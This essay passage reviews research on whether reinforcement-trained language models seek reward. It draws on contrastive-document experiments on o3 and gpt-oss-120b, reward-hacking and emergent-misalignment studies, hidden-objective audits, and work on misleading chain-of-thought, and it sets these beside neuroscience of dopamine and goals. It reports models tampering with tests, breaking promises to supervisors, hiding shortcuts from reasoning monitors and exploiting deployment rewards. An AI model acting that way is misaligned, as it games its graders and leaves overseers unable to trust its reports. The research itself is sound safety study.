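Each party gets about 4,600 documents, and the total length is nearly the same for each. The documents describe what the party rewards or prefers, but not how AI models respond, because a model might imitate the described response. Hu, Wright and colleagues showed that this can happen in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They trained models on documents that described a fictional Claude often doing this but included no examples of it. In the largest model of one series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%.

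Training on documents about a Claude that never hacked its reward lowered the rate to 3.5%. But it also raised the share of responses with reasoning about seeking reward from 0.5% to 2.2%, partly because some of the documents discussed how to maximize reward. Training on documents about reward can apparently make a model reason about it more, even when the documents describe good behavior. Both copies in the contrastive method are trained on many documents about graders, so the documents may create part of the gap between them. Comparisons between models trained on the same documents are therefore more trustworthy than the size of any one gap.

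### Models with known targets

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each, they told the model to favor that party and kept the cases where it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the party appeared as its own aim, and trained it on the results.

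On short Python problems, every gap favored the party the version had learned to please. When the documents set the grader against users, for instance, the version that pleased graders had a gap of 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, the version that pleased users still leaned slightly toward the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b had leaned toward the grader on all four sets. Training moved it toward users on each of them, but not far enough to reverse the lean on those three.

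The researchers blame the training, not the method, since this version had learned its target least well. Its answers to a direct question about whom it tried to please were "users" 82% of the time, while the other two versions' answers matched their own targets 99% and 94% of the time. Still, someone who saw only the final gaps on those three sets would have concluded that a model trained to please users cared slightly more about its grader.

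The method also assumes that the documents change the model's beliefs without changing its aims, but the two are hard to measure separately. The version that pleased the leadership almost always recalled what the leadership preferred, but it correctly answered what the fictional European regulation favored only 27% of the time. After training on the regulation's documents alone, it was always right, so it could learn the fact. In a closer analysis, the model recalled both preferences in 18% of its answers about the regulation but gave the leadership's, reasoning about what the leadership would want it to answer.

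### The grader's influence during o3's training

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run. They trained 36 copies of each, covering three coding styles, six pairs of parties and both directions of conflict, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. In ten of these sets, the copies faced a morally loaded choice, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of their code.

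To combine results, they compared log-odds instead of raw rates. On this scale, a rise from 95% to 98% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 60%, because a style the model already uses almost every time has little room to become more common.

Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap grew from the early checkpoint to the late one in every pair that included the grader, with an estimated probability of 1.000 that the increase was real. Pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to any authority in the documents. Results varied a lot between sets. On a set of realistic programming exercises, the probability of an increase was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on which party was paired with the grader. On tasks with an ethical dilemma, it was only 0.17 when the grader was paired with users, so that gap probably shrank.

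Late checkpoints also reason at greater length and mention the documents more often, which could widen the gap without any change in the model's goals. But the gap still increased among responses of similar length and among responses that recalled the documents correctly. The second check relied on little data, since at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on any of the ten morally loaded sets recalled the documents correctly.

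In the other four sets, the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned what users, the leadership or European law preferred, and nearly all its mentions of the documents concerned the grader. When the models side with the grader over users, it may therefore often be because they recall the grader's preference but not the users'. This would still be a real effect of training, but it is different from weighing both parties' wishes and choosing the grader's.

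### Breaking a promise

Another experiment made a model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model needed a tool to complete some code, but first had to promise a supervisor not to use it. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which each copy broke its promise.

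| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from a single finetuned copy. When the researchers repeated one of their coding-style settings five times on a smaller model, the results stayed within 6 points of each other, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the 78 points.

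The 87% rate was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any documents, so the belief that graders reward finishing did not make the model noticeably less honest. In the other copy, the belief that graders reward honesty cut the rate to 9%. One would expect both results if the model already assumed that finishing tasks earned reward.

In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate to well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made both copies more honest. That can't explain the gap between the late checkpoint's two copies, because both were also trained on text about honesty. The documents used to train the copy that kept breaking its promise even described honesty as what the developers wanted.

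In a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify a report, the gap was again small early and large late. If a model is honest because it thinks graders reward honesty, good results on an honesty evaluation are poor evidence of how it will behave when it thinks nobody is grading.

The documents worked like what psychologists call a contingency test, because o3 could still earn approval, but with a different action. Relabeling the hint as a cost instead changed the worth of the outcome. Late training had made o3 sensitive to both kinds of change, which is better evidence that it was pursuing approval than either result alone, although the two experiments used different tasks.

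This evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji did not find the effect in Olmo 3. Such a result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. A gap near zero could mean that a model doesn't seek reward or that training on the documents didn't work.

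### From exploiting tests to other misconduct

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models it had trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Both had learned to cheat by tampering with the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared them with the original models on short Python problems, looking at whether each chose comprehensions or loops.

| Model | Average grader gap before | Average grader gap after learning to exploit tests |
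|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents mentioned none of the exploits the models had learned, so a model that had only memorized tricks for passing tests should not have become more responsive to a grader's coding preferences. The result therefore suggests that gpt-oss-120b, at least, had learned a broader tendency to do what graders reward. Redwood Research also had the impression that training had affected this model more strongly than it had affected Kimi K2.5.

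Models that learn to hack their rewards may also misbehave in ways that no grader rewards. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the models learned about some exploits from documents or from their prompts, and then were rewarded for using them during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Afterwards, they also misbehaved in tests unrelated to those tasks.

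A model that pursued only high scores would have no reason to misbehave where misbehavior earns no reward. If learning to exploit tests makes a model behave worse in general, training has probably changed something broader than its pursuit of approval, such as how it tends to represent its own role.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models and publicly available tasks. Most of their models learned to exploit the tests, but other misconduct was inconsistent. The models with the most serious misconduct showed it in about 4 to 6% of cases on average when the prompt described the exploits. The average was about 6 to 13% for models that had learned about the exploits from documents.

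Much of the increase in the second group came from one test where a model could shift blame onto a colleague. One small model did so 65% of the time, but misbehaved in only 2.5 to 5.5% of cases on three other tests. The largest model, gpt-oss-120b, hardly changed when its prompt described the exploits. In two of the four models, reading the documents raised the rate of misconduct before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. Some of the spread may therefore come from what models read about reward hacking rather than from being rewarded for it.

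When a model's misconduct doesn't spread, the model may have learned to seek its grader's approval, or it may have learned only a few tricks. Tests without a grader can't distinguish these possibilities, because in either case the model would have no reason to misbehave. The contrastive method can, because it measures whether the model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

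### Finding a planted objective

Researchers can also test methods for finding goals by giving a model a goal and asking people who don't know it to identify it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Højmark and colleagues note that Marks's team also used documents to change a model's beliefs, here about what reward models prefer. Marks's team then trained the model to exploit some of these supposed preferences, and it also exploited others that training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

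The behaviors that the model showed without being trained to are the best evidence that it had the planted goal. They had little in common with the trained behaviors except the model's belief that reward models scored all of them highly. A model that had only learned the rewarded habits would not have shown the new ones.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three identified its objective, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal features. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed. An audit can evidently uncover a goal of this kind, but the successful teams had access that outsiders usually lack. A goal that someone planted may also be easier to find than one that emerged by accident from many kinds of training.

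### What written reasoning is worth

The reasoning that a model writes before it answers can sometimes show its goals. In one evaluation, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it should output an even number, and it answered 4. Someone who saw only the answer could have taken it for a mistake.

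On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about graders in 30 to 32% of the transcripts from two o3 checkpoints, and actions meant to satisfy a grader in 39 to 42%. So in at least some transcripts, the models acted to satisfy a grader without writing that they were trying to. Neither rate clearly rose from the early checkpoint to the late one, although the contrastive method found a marked increase between them. The researchers think the late checkpoint's long speculation about the purpose of each test made its reasoning harder to connect with its actions.

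Reasoning that never mentions a grader is weak evidence that the model isn't thinking about one. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader during training tasks, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so the representation was influencing its behavior.

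Training can also lead a model to write one thing and do another. In some runs, Golechha and colleagues added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. With a strong penalty, one model learned to exploit the tests while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The model wrote about the exploit more often when it was trained without the penalty. The penalty did not target reasoning about exploits, so a model can give a misleading account even when nobody has trained it to hide anything.

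Google described a more direct case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, developers accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement and missed the increase in hidden ones. Google cited this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

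People can also misreport what controls their behavior, as the cocaine users did when they called both buttons placebo, but nobody had trained those users to describe their choices in a certain way. The training that shapes a language model's actions can also shape its account of them, so before developers treat the model's written reasoning as evidence, they need to know whether training put any pressure on that reasoning.

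The contrastive method depends less on written reasoning, but one of its checks still uses it. To find out whether the models had recognized the documents as invented, Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 responses for signs of doubt and found one, in which a model suggested that the information about graders might be a red herring. This is some evidence that the models believed the documents, although a model could disbelieve them without writing that it did.

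### Approval as an end or as a means

A model might want approval for its own sake or, like a schemer, as a means to some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because both kinds act on their beliefs about the grader while a grader is present. They would differ once the grader could no longer affect the model's other goals, because a model that wanted approval only as a means would then have no reason to keep pleasing the grader.

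The discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* considers whether the late o3 checkpoint was protecting a long-term goal. One participant argued that a model with such a goal would not follow such an obvious hint, since getting caught could lead its developers to retrain it. The reply was that the model might correctly expect no serious consequences from misbehaving on a toy problem, or might have learned to pursue reward directly without thinking about its long-term goal each time. The model's written reasoning did not settle the question, because it contained so many guesses about what the testers wanted that it could support almost any interpretation.

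The person who made this reply doubted that this model was coherently pursuing a long-term goal, but only because it was not capable enough at long tasks. That reason becomes weaker as models improve. The released version of o3 followed the hint less often, but here too it is unclear how much safety training removed the tendency and how much it taught the model to recognize tests.

The contrastive method might help if researchers changed the documents. One copy of a model could learn that developers use a grader's scores to decide how to train it, and the other that nobody uses the scores. If the model wants approval only as a means to something else, the second copy should care much less about the grader. If the second copy kept pleasing the grader just as much, it might want approval for its own sake, but it might also be acting out of habit, like an overtrained rat that keeps pressing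 a lever for food it no longer wants.

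## Differences between brains and trained models

Brains and trained models differ in at least five ways that limit what evidence about one can show about the other. For example, an overtrained rat will eventually stop pressing the lever if pellets stop coming, but a released language model whose parameters no longer change can indefinitely keep giving the kinds of responses that were rewarded in training.

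### Reward during choice

Dopamine trains an animal by triggering changes in the connections between neurons. Van Swieten and Bogacz explain in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) that dopamine also makes neurons in the striatum more or less excitable right away. Researchers long assumed that bursts of dopamine trained the animal and that the slow background level affected excitability. Newer evidence, including the finding by Hennig and colleagues that bursts make mice lick, has made this division less clear.

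A language model's training score has no such immediate effect, and the model usually receives no score after developers release it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a model it did a good job in a chat does not change its parameters. The praise may affect the model's next reply, but only as more text in the prompt.

In models, scores are used only for training, so evidence that dopamine makes a cue attractive to an animal doesn't show that a high training score makes anything attractive to a model. The role of scores in models also doesn't show that dopamine only trains animals. If a language model has something like "wanting", it must be in the network's activity while the model is choosing, so reading the training log won't reveal it.

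### Learning after release

Most language models still don't learn from use as animals do. According to Transformer, when Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading from a separate database. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* notes that a released system is often no better on day 500 than on day one, despite the records it has accumulated.

There are now exceptions, such as Composer, a model that the coding-tool company Cursor retrains on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model's parameters and checks for regressions. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent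 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer began to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided negative rewards. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Neither behavior shows that reward was Composer's goal. Training reduced failed attempts, so behavior that avoided the penalty could become more common just because the alternatives did worse.

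Even Composer learns somewhat differently from a rat. Each version's parameters stay fixed while people use it, and the next version learns from all the users together.

In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues produced a stranger exception by having a language model edit its own parameters. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that the model received its graded answers to math problems and looked for what was going wrong. It found a pattern in its internal activity that separated finished answers from those that ran out of tokens, and weakened that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. The model could reason about the grades directly, and no separate training procedure used them to change its parameters.

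For most models, we can't infer a goal from persistent behavior. If a rat works for something for months, some reward is probably maintaining the behavior, but a model with fixed parameters can keep behaving the same way without any reward. But a test of such a model stays valid while its parameters are fixed, at least if its prompt and stored notes don't change much. A test of Composer, whose parameters change during deployment, may be out of date the same afternoon. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the general problem that developers now evaluate a model before release and assume it won't change afterward.

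### Goals that create rewards

When an AI model is trained, a grader gives the training procedure a score, but nothing in an animal's surroundings provides one. The animal's brain has to work out how good an apple tastes. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, call this the "reward paradox". Evolution may have set the value of food and warmth, but it can hardly have set the value of finishing a crossword. Juechems and Summerfield propose that people form an idea of a desired state, such as being a lawyer, and that progress toward it then acts as reward.

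*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews evidence that goals affect what people find rewarding. Marathon runners' satisfaction, for example, depends on the time they were aiming for. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019), people sometimes had to pick the best option and sometimes the worst. Their choices and brain activity depended more on how well an option fit the task than on how rewarding it was. The researchers also found separate signals of expected reward, so the goal had not replaced reward altogether.

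*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) describes a later experiment that tested whether an instruction alone could turn a meaningless image into a reward. Students saw six pictures 12 times each and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each one. In some blocks, a correct press produced "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, each trial began with two abstract images, one labeled "goal" and the other "nongoal", and a correct press produced the goal image.

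The students learned the keys from these images, but not as well as from points, even when a single image was the goal for a whole block. Accuracy fell further as the number of image pairs in a block rose from one to four, although only one pair mattered on any trial. The students recognized the goal image as well as they recognized a point, so they had not simply forgotten the goal. Molinaro and Collins think that keeping a goal in mind uses some of the working memory that learning also needs.

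Another 51 students learned from eight geometric figures, half of them goals. In some blocks, a single feature, such as being filled in, identified every goal. In others, the students had to consider shape, color and fill together. Each figure appeared equally often in both kinds of block, but the students chose more accurately when one feature was enough. Molinaro and Collins infer that people replace a list of goals with a simple rule that takes little effort to apply. Students who recognized rewards faster also tended to learn better, but this is a correlation, and better learning may have caused the faster recognition.

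An earlier brain-imaging study, *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, found that new images used in this way produce reward-like signals in dopaminergic circuits. People may not want the images for their own sake, though. Rigoli (2026) notes in *On the origin of the reward function* that someone following instructions may really want to feel capable, avoid boredom or please the experimenter, and the Berkeley students were also earning course credit. But even if the images were only a means to these ends, the instructions determined which image worked as a reward.

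Animals can acquire new rewards too, though more slowly. Rigoli describes a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. The experimenters presented a cue before sugar water, then made the sugar water disgusting by pairing it with illness. The animals still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. A rat could presumably come to value the click of a food dispenser in the same way, and the click would then reinforce other actions.

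A coding model's goals do not affect the rewards it gets from an external grader. If the model came to care about elegant programs, the grader would still give 1 to ugly programs that passed and 0 to elegant ones that failed. A brain's reward response to a new image can therefore be evidence of a goal the person already has, whereas a training score is evidence only of what the grader checks. The contrast would be weaker for a model that graded its own answers in training, since its goals could then affect its rewards.

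We also can't infer from training runs that people must get all their goals from earlier rewards. Juechems and Summerfield describe reward as progress toward a goal, but they admit that their account risks being circular. If reward depends on already having a goal, people can't have chosen the goal for its reward, and they say they don't know how people do choose.

### Rewards tied to bodily needs

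Juechems and Summerfield took their idea from an older theory about the body. In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce drives such as hunger and thirst. In the modern version, the brain has a set point for each need, and

reward = distance from the set points before an event − distance after it

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its straight-line distance from the two set points is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Drinking one unit of water leaves it 3 units short of each and reduces the distance to 4.24, so the water's reward is the reduction, 0.76.

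| Short of food by | Short of water by | Reward of one unit of food | Reward of one unit of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The same water is rewarding in the first row and slightly punishing in the second. An observer would have to know the state of the animal's body to know what the water was worth to it.

Dopamine also depends on bodily state. Van Swieten and Bogacz discuss recordings by Cone and colleagues from animals that received salt after a cue, either when short of sodium or when not. They explain the recordings with a changed prediction error:

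δ = m × (r − V)

The need, m, is the gap between the desired and current levels of sodium, r is the amount of salt, and V is the amount the animal has learned to expect. The predicted response at the cue is m × V. The table uses the paper's settings, where r is 0.5 and m is 2 for a depleted animal or 0.2 for one near balance. It treats V as 0 after training near balance, because learning in the model is 100 times slower in that state.

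| Trained | Tested | Predicted response to cue | Predicted response to salt | Recorded dopamine response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted | Depleted | 1.0 | 0 | to the cue |
| Depleted | Near balance | 0.1 | 0 | none |
| Near balance | Depleted | 0 | 1.0 | to the salt |
| Near balance | Near balance | 0 | 0.1 | none |

A classical prediction error without m would be the same in all four rows.

The set-point theory doesn't explain everything animals do. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that animals keep eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs, and that hungry animals drink saccharin solution, which doesn't nourish them. The evidence for set points outside the body is also preliminary. In one study, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their earnings depended on how many they had of the scarcer animal. Their choices depended about equally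 on the animals on offer and on the current imbalance. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how far a choice restored the balance, but restoring the balance also earned them money.

A language model has no body to keep in balance, and a passed test usually scores 1 whether it is the model's first or its millionth. A rat that stops eating when it is full reveals something about its goal. A model that never stops may have no goal, or it may have one that nothing has made less valuable, so we can't conclude that its desire is insatiable. Animals often stop when they have had enough, but that gives us no reason to expect the same of a model trained on a score, unless its designers build in something like a set point.

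### Reading about reward

Rats probably don't pursue natural dopamine bursts, partly because they don't know that dopamine exists. This reasoning doesn't apply to a language model, whose training data describes reward, graders and the training of similar models. The model can think about what a grader would score highly before any grader has scored it. Turner therefore came to treat the effect of reinforcement learning on such thoughts as an open question.

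A model's written statements about reward are correspondingly weaker evidence of its goals. A model that writes that it wants a high score may be repeating something it has read, whereas a rat that could indicate it was pressing a lever for dopamine could hardly have learned the idea from other rats. Researchers therefore need to check whether the model's actions change when its beliefs about the grader change, as Højmark and colleagues did by using documents to change those beliefs. People are in between, since they can learn about their own dopamine from a book and adopt a goal because an experimenter asks them to.

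### Brains as a guide to future AI

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes outlines why he expects a future kind of AI to resemble the brain much more closely than current models do. Such an AI would have an explicit reward function, learn continually, and plan with a learned model of the world (model-based reinforcement learning). Its safety would depend heavily on how its designers wrote the reward function, and Byrnes thinks the problem of writing a safe one remains unsolved despite recent progress in AI.

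If Byrnes is right, the first two differences would largely disappear for these systems, because reward would reach them while they were acting and learning. Rats that press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons would then be a closer parallel to an AI that found a way to set its own reward. But the AI could read about its reward function, so it might look for a way to do this, whereas Olds's rats had to find the lever by chance.

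Today's language models fit this description poorly because they get much of their ability from predicting human text. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* discusses later reinforcement learning as a "thin layer" of consequentialism, the tendency to choose actions for their results. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes argues that a model can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. If a language model did learn continually, that ability would come from the code that collects data and updates its parameters. Composer's learning happens this way, in Cursor's training system.

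However, even a small amount of reinforcement learning after pretraining can have a large effect. For example, o3 became more responsive to its grader's preferences during a single reinforcement learning run. Brains may be useful for thinking about what this later training does, even if they are a poor model of how a language model acquires most of its knowledge.

Despite these differences, experimenters in both fields can separate the signal that trains a system from the outcome it pursues. Steinberg and colleagues did so with artificial dopamine bursts, and Langosco and colleagues by moving the coin in CoinRun. Neither result depends on a training score working like dopamine. Experiments on AI can be better controlled, because researchers can start with two identical copies of a model and change only one thing, while no two rats are alike.
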